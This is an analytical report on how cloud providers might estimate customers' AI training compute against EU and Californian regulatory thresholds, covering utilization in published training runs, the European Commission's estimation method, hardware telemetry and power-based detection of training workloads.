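Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found that in 52.7 percent of about 40 million execution records in the same Alibaba trace, the program never became ready to run, even though the assigned machine had enough GPUs. This is a share of records, not hours, so a failed start of a few minutes counts as much as a week of training. Most of the records are for offline inference, where only 42 percent became ready, compared with 92 percent for training.

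Smaller university clusters also had low activity. The Princeton cluster had 319 GPUs, and on average 29 percent of their SM capacity was busy over ten days in fall 2024. Half of the jobs averaged less than 5 percent. *DeepShare* (2026) reports an average of 19.8 percent over one week for 219 GPUs at another university. Both cluster averages include GPUs that nobody had reserved, so they overstate the gap between allocation and use. At Princeton, jobs whose GPUs were idle from start to finish took up only 2.8 percent of reserved GPU time.

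Older production traces show the same problem at a smaller scale. *MLaaS in the Wild*, by Weng, Xiao and colleagues, analyzes two months of 2020 data from an Alibaba cluster with more than 6,000 GPUs. A 2025 survey cited by Zhang and Liao reports typical GPU utilization of 25 to 50 percent in production clusters at Alibaba, SenseTime, Microsoft and other organizations. These figures predate much of the growth in generative AI, and the underlying studies did not all measure use the same way.

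None of these clusters is a good model for a training run near a legal threshold. At Princeton, 95 percent of jobs requested a single GPU. The largest generative AI job in the 2025 Alibaba trace used more than 2,000 high-end GPUs and over 800,000 GPU-hours. If those GPUs were no faster than H100s and the total was close to 800,000, the job was still well short of 1.4 million GPU-hours. Long training jobs also tend to use their GPUs more steadily. Li and colleagues found that training kept GPUs busy around the clock, while online inference rose and fell with demand. For the training jobs in the 2026 university data, GPUs with a loaded program were nearly idle 13 percent of the time.

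Idle time does not affect the compute ceiling, but it does affect a best estimate, and an auditor could easily subtract it twice. A utilization figure averaged over all the hours the job held its chips already accounts for idle time. If the developer measured utilization only while training was making progress, the auditor has to subtract the idle hours from the job's total before applying the figure.

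## Converting accelerator-hours to operations in four published training runs

A provider that converts a customer's accelerator-hours to operations usually has to assume a utilization. It can test the assumption on training runs whose developers have published both the hours and the size of the model, but few developers publish both. Four have published at least part of the data needed for the test: Meta for Llama 3.1 405B (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3 (2024), the Italian firm Engineering Group for EngGPT2 (2026) and Thomson Reuters for Thomson (2026). The largest of these runs took more than 600 times as many operations as the smallest.

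### Counting operations from the model

The check is a second estimate of training compute that leaves out the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, those the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying values by parameters and adding up the results. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on the values each layer received from the previous one. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations, for a total of 6. *Benchmarking Distilled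 Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lenovo, uses the same split.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, because it sends the token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so an analyst who put the total into the formula would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 18.

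The formula also omits most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Only about 5 percent of that model's training used very long texts.

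### Two utilization figures for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained all 405 billion parameters of this model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its model card, the information sheet published with the model, lists 30.84 million H100-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate, one hour can hold at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP, so the implied utilization is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (30.84 million × 3.56 × 10^18) ≈ 35 percent

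Meta itself reported a model FLOP utilization of 38 to 43 percent, a range that Wani and colleagues use for their own estimates. Model FLOP utilization is the number of tokens a cluster processes per second divided by the number it could process at its peak rate. Meta's range differs from the 35 percent mainly because it describes particular cluster configurations while training is under way. The 35 percent is an average over all the hours on the model card, which may include restarts, waiting and later stages of training.

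The formula also accounts for part of the gap. Using the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP raises the implied utilization to 37 percent. At Meta's reported rates, that many operations would take 26.5 to 30.0 million hours, which leaves 0.8 to 4.3 million hours unexplained.

Hardware failures probably account for little of this. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered utilization by only about 1 percent. Fine-tuning may account for more. They roughly estimate that it used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 percent of the total, but fine-tuning often uses chips less efficiently than the main run. At 10 percent utilization, it would have taken about a million H100-hours.

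A provider that assumed 40 percent would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP for this run, which is 16 percent above the formula's result and easily accurate enough to detect a crossing of the European threshold. The compute ceiling of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would have been much less useful, because the provider could not have used it to rule out a crossing of the Californian threshold, even though the run used less than half that threshold's compute.

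Smaller models in the same family show that 40 percent utilization is not always a safe assumption. Wani and colleagues list 7.0 million H100-hours for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.46 million for Llama 3.1 8B. The operations they list imply utilization of 26 percent for the 70B model and 14 percent for the 8B model. They do not explain the low figures. The hours might include work outside the main training run, or the smaller runs might have used their chips less efficiently. Either way, a provider that assumed 40 percent for the 8B model would have overestimated the model's training compute almost threefold.

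### The number format and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.788 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower connections between chips but the same peak rates in the formats used for training. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the hours equal about 57 days on the full cluster.

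The compute ceiling depends on which number format the provider assumes:

| Format | Compute ceiling | Implied utilization | Estimate at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 17% | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

The 16-bit ceiling is less than 1 percent below the threshold of 10^25 operations, and the 8-bit ceiling is about twice the threshold. A provider that knew the customer had used only 16-bit arithmetic could therefore have ruled out a crossing. Without that knowledge, it would have had to use the 8-bit ceiling and could not have ruled one out.

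DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic and kept more sensitive parts in higher precision, so neither peak rate fits the run exactly. At 40 percent utilization, the 16-bit row still gives the better estimate, because the 8-bit calculations ran far less than twice as fast in practice. A provider that learned the correct format but left its assumed utilization unchanged would have increased its overestimate from about 20 percent to 140 percent. Utilization figures from 16-bit runs therefore should not be applied to the 8-bit peak rate without evidence that the customer's code reaches a similar share of it.

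### Utilization changes between phases

EngGPT2 is a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. *ENGGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the model's compute by phase, which few developers report. The developers trained it on Nvidia's A100, an older chip with a 16-bit peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

| Phase | A100-hours | Utilization | FLOP |
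|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general text | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Training on longer texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training on selected data, such as reasoning problems | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training, including fine-tuning | 4,000 | Below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | 253,000 | 20% overall | 5.7 × 10^22 |

The overall 20 percent is the total number of operations divided by the ceiling for all 253,000 hours. It mostly reflects pre-training, since the other three phases accounted for 7 percent of the hours and only 3 percent of the operations. Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the low rate in post-training to small batches of data, frequent synchronization between chips, evaluation steps and text generation, in which the model produces one token at a time.

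A provider that assumed 40 percent utilization would have estimated 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the whole EngGPT2 project, twice the developer's figure. The error would have put the model above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, instead of below it.

The formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP for 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, 21 percent below the developer's hardware-based total. Rounding explains some of the difference. According to the model's published specifications, 20.27 percent of its parameters are active, or about 3.2 billion, which raises the result to 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Attention may explain some of the rest, since it makes up a larger share of the computation in a small model.

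Pre-training ran for about 23 days on as many as 512 GPUs. Multiplying the two gives 283,000 GPU-hours, 20 percent more than the developer counted, because the run did not use all 512 GPUs throughout. For the phase with longer texts, the same calculation gives about 10,000 GPU-hours instead of 2,000. A record of a customer's largest cluster is therefore a poor substitute for GPU-hours added up as the cluster grows and shrinks.

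### A run that starts from another developer's model

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters and its partners took Qwen3.5-397B, whose parameters are free to download, and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work. They had at most 368 Nvidia B200 GPUs available, and the final run for the larger Thomson model took three weeks.

If all 368 GPUs worked on that run for the full three weeks, it used about 185,000 B200-hours. Nvidia states a 16-bit peak rate of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the B200, more than twice that of the H100. At that rate, the run would have used at most 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At an assumed utilization of 30 percent, it would have used 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

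The actual number of hours may have been considerably lower. Chen and colleagues estimate that the GPUs for the final run cost less than $450,000, which is less than $2.43 an hour if the run used all 185,000 hours. At $5 an hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed for a GPU in 2023, the same budget would buy 90,000 hours, and the estimate at 30 percent utilization would be 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A provider with a complete usage file would know the hours but would still have to guess the utilization.

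A more serious gap is that these hours exclude the training of Qwen3.5, and the provider that rented out the B200s would have no record of that training. Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters. If its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number Ciarfaglia and colleagues give for the earlier Qwen3, the formula gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the ceiling for Thomson's entire final run.

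### The European Commission's method

To determine whether they have crossed 10^25 FLOP, developers can use an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, still treats the guidelines as current but gives 2026 dates for them, which conflict with the Commission's.

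In the annex, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods for estimating training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the peak performance of each chip, the

 length of training and the average utilization (C = N × H × L × U). If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The other method counts operations from the model's architecture, and the annex gives an approximation for this count of 6 × parameters × training tokens. Operations count equally in every number format, so an 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one.

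The developer may use either method, or another one, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. It must also document its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. With that margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. If the margin holds, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP leaves it uncertain whether the run crossed the threshold.

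The Commission's examples show how much a hardware-based estimate depends on utilization. For a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 35 percent implied by Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate would be 4.6 × 10^23, about 30 percent lower and at the edge of the permitted error. At EngGPT2's 20 percent, it would be 60 percent lower than the Commission's figure. The 50 percent assumption matters little in the annex, where the examples only illustrate the method and the choice of 10^23 as an indicative figure. But a provider that used it to screen customers would probably flag many who had not crossed the threshold.

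### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues give a typical utilization of 20 to 60 percent for training language models. The published hours for Meta, DeepSeek and Engineering Group imply utilization at the lower end of that range, and in one case below it.

| Model | Accelerator-hours | FLOP | Implied utilization at the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |
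| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 million (H100) | 6.6 × 10^24 | 26% |
| EngGPT2 | 253,000 (A100) | 5.7 × 10^22 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million (H100) | 7.5 × 10^23 | 14% |

Five models, three of them from one company, are too few to establish a typical utilization. But utilization averaged over all published hours should generally be lower than utilization measured during steady training, and a provider's records resemble the published hours. For a large run, about 35 percent looks like a more reasonable best estimate than 50 or 60 percent.

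Erben and colleagues also compare the hardware-based method with the formula for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that found a maximum factor of about 2. The gap varied too much between models for a provider to correct it by dividing every estimate by 1.4. The comparison relies on developers who chose to publish this information, so it may not represent those who publish nothing.

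Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within a factor of about 1.2 of each. An annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which would be slightly lower. The study treats a more than tenfold difference between the estimates as evidence of false reporting. That test would catch only gross errors. If a developer halved one of its figures, the resulting gap might well look like normal disagreement between the methods.

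A cloud provider can usually apply only the hardware-based method, because the formula requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, which developers often keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation partly because it reveals less about the model. The hardware-based method also counts computation that the formula leaves out, as long as that computation runs on hardware the developer controls.

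According to the study, utilization readings cover the GPU as a whole, so they cannot separate two programs running on it at the same time. If a customer trains one model in 16-bit arithmetic while another answers users' questions in 8-bit on the same GPU, neither the hours nor the combined utilization would show how much went into training. The study recommends using the peak rate of the smallest number format in such cases, which may overstate the total. According to the study, this kind of sharing is rare in the largest training runs because they need most of a chip's memory.

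### Which hours count toward which model

Once the provider has converted the hours, someone still has to match the operations to a model.

**Failed runs and experiments.** The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through what its developers learn, such as exploratory research. Erben and colleagues also recommend excluding abandoned branches of training. This excluded work can be a large part of a customer's bill. Thomson Reuters and its partners spent about $40 million on development, most of it on reusable research, infrastructure and experiments, while GPUs for the final run cost less than $450,000. The $40 million includes salaries and other costs, so GPU-hours would not follow the same ratio. But if they had kept all 368 GPUs for the three months of model development, a provider would have recorded about 800,000 B200-hours. The 8-bit ceiling for those hours is 1.3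 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, while the ceiling for the final run alone is 3.0 × 10^24.

Crashes create a smaller problem. When a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, the work done since that checkpoint has no effect on the final parameters. The Commission's annex does not mention such work. A scheduler log might record the crash, but the provider would also need the time of the last checkpoint to know how much to subtract.

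In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or actions, receives scores for them and adjusts its parameters accordingly. Producing the answers or actions is inference, but it is also part of training, and it can take far more computation than adjusting the parameters. Erben and colleagues would count both. They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it.

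The formula can miss most of this work if D includes only the tokens the model learns from. Suppose a language model writes ten answers of equal length and learns from one. For each token in the length of one answer, writing all ten takes 10 × 2 = 20 operations per active parameter and learning from one takes 6, so the formula counts only 6 of the 26 operations.

Reinforcement learning also makes hours harder to convert to operations. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. If, for illustration, post-training ran at 10 percent utilization and the earlier training at 35 percent, post-training would take 47 percent of the hours and average utilization would fall to 23 percent. A provider that assumed 35 percent throughout would overestimate the model's total operations by half.

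Developers often train models on synthetic data, such as text written by another model. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this data if the data is not publicly accessible, including any that the developer later discards. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. If the data is publicly accessible, none of that computation needs to be counted. The same GPU-hours can therefore be inside or outside the total depending on whether the developer releases the dataset, and no usage record would show whether it did.

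Unlike the Commission, Erben and colleagues recommended excluding reusable synthetic data altogether, because other developers could also train on it. They acknowledge, however, that the AI Act's recitals name synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Generating training data can take a significant amount of computation compared with the training it supports. Wani and colleagues estimate the computation used in distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. In their example, a model with 685 billion parameters generates 600 million tokens, and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on them. They calculate 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP for generating the tokens and 2.9 × 10^19 for the training. The first figure is probably much too high because the larger model is a mixture of experts and uses only about 37 billion parameters per token. Counting only those parameters,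 generation takes about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is still more than the training. Under the Commission's rules, the developer of the small model need not count the computation used to train the larger one.

The compute used to train a base model counts toward the total for every model built from it. Suppose a customer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model and develops two products from separate copies, one with a further 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 5 × 10^23. The first product crosses the European threshold at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the second stays below it at 9.5 × 10^24. The provider sees a total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as if the customer had trained two unrelated models with 5.75 × 10^24 each, both below the threshold.

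The hours therefore cannot be divided among the models, because some hours belong to more than one model. The Commission applies the same principle when a developer merges several models or starts from existing parameters, so Qwen3.5's training matters for Thomson. The guidelines also have separate rules on when a company that modifies another developer's model takes on its own legal duties. Applying any of these rules requires knowing which parameters went into which model, and that information is normally in the developer's files.

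### The hours that leave a crossing uncertain

The range of hours over which a provider cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on what the provider knows. Suppose first that a customer used H100s only to train a single model, with no experiments, and that the provider knows the training was in 16-bit arithmetic. By the earlier table of H100-hours, the model would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 4.7 million hours at 60 percent utilization and after 14 million at 20 percent. Between those figures, the provider could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. If it assumed the 35 percent utilization implied by Llama 3.1 405B, it would estimate that the crossing occurred at about 8 million hours.

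If the provider does not know the number format, the uncertain range starts much lower, at the 8-bit floor of 1.4 million hours, and still ends at 14 million. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million hours fall within this range, although the model used only a third of the threshold's compute. Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million hours are well above it. The upper limit is less reliable than the lower one because it depends on utilization of at least 20 percent, which Llama 3.1 8B apparently did not reach.

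Using the same chips for other work raises the upper limit further. If a third of the hours went to failed runs, experiments or inference for users, a customer might need 21 million hours to take one model past 10^25 operations. For the customer with 500 machines in the earlier billing example, the uncertainty would begin on day 15 and could last until day 220.

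## Measuring operations and recognizing training from hardware telemetry

A provider that knows only a customer's accelerator-hours has to guess the utilization, which can leave it unsure for months whether the customer has crossed a compute threshold. Telemetry, meaning readings from hardware while it runs, can replace that guess with a measurement and help distinguish training from inference. Some readings come from counters inside the chip and others from a meter on its power supply.

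### Busy time and utilization

Monitoring tools usually use "GPU utilization" to mean the share of time the chip is running any program. A program waiting for data still counts as running, so utilization can be 100 percent while the chip does almost no arithmetic.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured the difference between busy time and utilization in almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. They varied the batch size, the number of text samples processed at once. The chips averaged about 1 percent of their peak rate with one sample at a time and 28 to 44 percent with 128. On AMD's MI210, one of the six, the busy-time figure was 100 percent at every batch size. A provider that mistook this figure for utilization would overestimate the operations about a hundredfold at a batch size of 1 and by a factor of two to four at 128.

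Power consumption is also an imperfect guide to the number of operations. At the smallest batch size, the chips did less than a twentieth of the arithmetic they did at the largest, but drew about 60 percent as much power. Enskat and Wiesner predicted a chip's power from its utilization with an average error of 3.5 to 13.7 percent, depending on the chip. The error fell to about 1 percent when they fitted a separate formula for each number format and batch size. A provider would instead have to estimate operations from power, and the customer's code determines both the format and the batch size.

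### Overall FLOP Utilization

In May 2026, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia published *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, which presents a way to estimate utilization from two counters that Nvidia's chips already have. They call the estimate Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU).

Nvidia's data-center chips do nearly all their AI arithmetic in Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers. In one clock cycle, an H100's Tensor Cores can do 16 times as many 16-bit operations as its general-purpose cores can do 32-bit ones. The method therefore ignores the general-purpose cores and needs only these readings:

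1. Tensor Pipe Activity is the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are executing instructions. The chip averages it over a period of up to 30 seconds.
2. The clock frequency is the number of cycles per second at the moment of the reading. A chip slows its clock when it gets too hot or draws too much power, and then does fewer operations per second.

The formula combines them:

OFU = Tensor Pipe Activity × (clock frequency ÷ maximum Tensor Core frequency)

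The H100's Tensor Cores have a maximum clock speed of 1,830 MHz in the formats common in training. If they are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 1,352 MHz, the average that Pedersen and colleagues recorded during one sustained calculation, OFU is 0.5 × 1,352 ÷ 1,830, or 37 percent. Dividing by 1,980 MHz, the maximum for the rest of the chip, would give 34 percent.

Each clock reading captures only one moment, so a single reading can mislead. Averaging readings taken 30 seconds apart over 50 minutes reduced the sampling error to less than a quarter of a percentage point.

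Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications for which they knew the exact number of operations. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the chip and the number format. OFU was usually too high because the chip works in blocks of fixed size, and when a matrix does not fill the last block, the chip pads it with zeros and multiplies those too. After a correction for padding, at least 95 percent of the results for every chip and format were within 2 points.

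In a harder test, the team compared OFU with the utilization that training software had reported for 608 real training jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0 and 25.1 percent. But for individual jobs, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical value, and their correlation was only 0.53.

The correlation of 0.78 in the paper's abstract excludes 82 jobs whose software had miscounted the operations. Excluding them is reasonable. In one of these jobs, the software reported 54 percent utilization because it assumed that part of the model was four times as wide as it really was. Correcting the error lowered the software figure to 18 percent, which was still below the OFU of 26 percent. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the large disagreements to errors in the software, but that cannot be the whole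 explanation, because the two figures differed by more than 10 points in one in six of the remaining jobs.

Agreement was better for large jobs, the kind that might approach a threshold. Among jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the average difference was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, depending on job size. In a separate test on 6,144 GPUs over 711 hours, the two measures agreed to within 1 point on average. All these tests come from Nvidia's own researchers, so an independent test would be valuable.

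OFU can also differ from the software's figure because it counts repeated work. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. In one run on 256 GPUs, the software left out this recalculation and reported 26 percent, while OFU was 34 percent. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens also leaves out recalculation, which is one reason a hardware-based count of operations can exceed a count from the formula.

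### The number format is still missing

OFU gives the utilization (U) needed to convert hours to operations, but not the peak rate (H), which depends on the number format. Tensor Pipe Activity counts active cycles regardless of format, so an OFU of 35 percent means twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

Even so, the measurement can rule out a threshold crossing when the bill alone cannot. After 30 days, the customer with 500 machines has used 2.88 million H100-hours. The 8-bit ceiling for those hours is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. If OFU averaged 35 percent, the customer did at most 7.2 × 10^24 operations, even if all of them were 8-bit. Adding 6 percentage points to OFU for error raises this maximum to 8.4 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

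The number format matters more on newer chips, which also support 4-bit arithmetic at four times the 16-bit rate. Nvidia's long test used 6,144 GB200 GPUs, which support both formats. In 711 hours, they could have done at most 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.6 × 10^26 in 4-bit, so only the 4-bit maximum exceeds California's threshold.

That run mixed three formats. Pedersen and colleagues weighted each format's peak rate by the number of operations in that format. A provider would not normally have this breakdown. Profiling tools can count operations by format, but someone has to set them up for each job, and they slow the program down.

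### Distinguishing training from inference

OFU covers all the work on a chip, including inference. A provider could estimate the share that went to training by using workload classification, which infers the type of work from patterns in the readings.

The most extensive recent test, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026), took nine readings from each GPU once a second: busy time, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock frequencies, and the data sent and received over the chip's link to the rest of the computer. Any recent Nvidia GPU can supply these readings without slowing the customer's program.

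They collected the readings during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer, to recognize training from 30 seconds of readings.

On runs it had not seen, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and mistook 3.06 percent of the other work for training. It was also at least 99.4 percent accurate on each GPU model that was absent from its own training data.

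Training and inference should produce different hardware telemetry. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, so it uses more energy per token, and its memory and power readings follow a different pattern over time.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested disguised training. The classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of the hardest cases, which it had not seen before.

Earlier classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. Rahman and Tajdari cite 2022 work by Tang and colleagues showing that AI workloads could be distinguished from other computing when nobody tried to disguise them.

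The 2026 results are for small workloads. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five GPU-minutes each, and none used more than eight GPUs. Large runs may be easier to recognize because their chips exchange data in regular patterns, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs. But these experiments don't show how often the classifier would be wrong on a cluster of 10,000 chips running a customer's ordinary work for months.

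### Ten training runs among a thousand other workloads

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 10 training runs and 1,000 other workloads, and the June 2026 rates apply to each workload. The classifier flags about 10 of the training runs (98.9 percent) and about 31 of the other workloads (3.06 percent), so about one in four of the 41 alarms is correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, where about 62 percent of the runs were training, 97 percent of the alarms were correct.

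To make nine out of ten alarms correct, a second check would have to dismiss 30 of the 31 false alarms and keep all 10 correct ones. It would also need different evidence from the first check. Repeating the classification on the next 30 seconds would remove some chance errors, but a workload that resembles training would probably trigger the alarm again.

The provider could first use billing data to narrow the pool, since most of the 31 workloads would be far too small to matter. It would then classify only the work of customers who have used at least 1.4 million H100-hours, the floor for the European threshold. If there were 20 such customers and half of them were training models, the classifier would produce about 10 correct alarms and 0.3 false ones at the same rates.

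The problem returns when a large customer does both kinds of work. Suppose a customer uses 1 million H100-hours for training and 9 million for inference. The classifier would correctly label about 989,000 hours as training, but it would also mislabel 275,000 inference hours as training. The total of 1.26 million would be 26 percent too high but still below 1.4 million, so the provider might conclude that the customer could not have crossed the threshold.

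That conclusion is safe only if none of the inference counts toward a model's training total. But some of it can count, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private, and a classifier may well label both as inference. Classification can therefore make the estimate too low as well as too high.

### Detecting training from power

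Readings from inside a chip pass through software, and whoever controls that software could report false values. A meter outside the chip avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested such a meter, a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. Using five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data.

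The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, they used a classifier built with examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An additional rule raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. But installing a probe on every GPU would be a major undertaking in a cluster of thousands.

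A single meter for a whole data center would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) examined whether such a meter could detect a large training run. In these runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, typically repeating this cycle about once a second. The facility's power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, so it has a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

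The rhythm drifts as some chips slow down, so a detector set to one fixed frequency loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a slowly changing frequency. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The method needs at least two meter readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

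A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per period would still produce about three false alarms a day at a facility that did no training. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran a test that combined the evidence from a full day, and it produced only 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the daily test detected 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguises that worked best against the detector required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

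All the detection results come from simulated power data. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They also warn that the method detects training only indirectly, through a rhythm in power use. Large batches of inference, or a chip's own power management, could produce a similar rhythm and raise the false-alarm rate.

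In the simulation, one workload accounted for 90 percent of the AI power behind the meter. A cloud data center, however, may serve dozens of customers, and a meter for the whole building would not show which of them was training. Separate meters for each customer's racks might show this, but the study did not test them.

Power is much less useful for counting operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a companion paper, measured how much undeclared computation on an A100 could go undetected in a power record. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same power can correspond to very different numbers of operations.

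In the worst case, the hidden operations could equal 116 percent of the machine's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers found that an operator could hide at least 41 percent in practice. The upper limit fell to 5.9 percent under the most restrictive conditions, in which the inspector had much more information and could, for example, rerun the declared work.

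### Operation logs in tamper-resistant hardware

Even a perfect count of each chip's operations would not show which operations went into which model. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose hardware that would track this. Each accelerator would have a small monitoring processor and an enclosure that would at least reveal physical tampering.

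The monitor would log the number of operations on its own chip. When the chip sent data to another chip, the log would travel with the data. The receiving monitor would add any new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keep the higher count. When a model left the cluster, a signed copy of the log could accompany it.

Keeping a separate log entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only one running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

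Such a log would tie operations to a model, not just to a customer. But it would count every operation that could have contributed to the model, including those from an unrelated experiment run on the same chip since its last restart. Data from outside the cluster would also have to be explained. If a developer started with another company's model, as Thomson Reuters did, the log would show that a large file had entered the cluster, but it would not include the operations used to train that model unless the file came with its own signed log.

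The design also assumes that each monitor can count its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the count could come from performance counters, the program's instructions or power readings. Power readings alone would be a poor choice, given the results on hidden computation. A monitor using a counter such as Tensor Pipe Activity would still need to know the number format to count operations.

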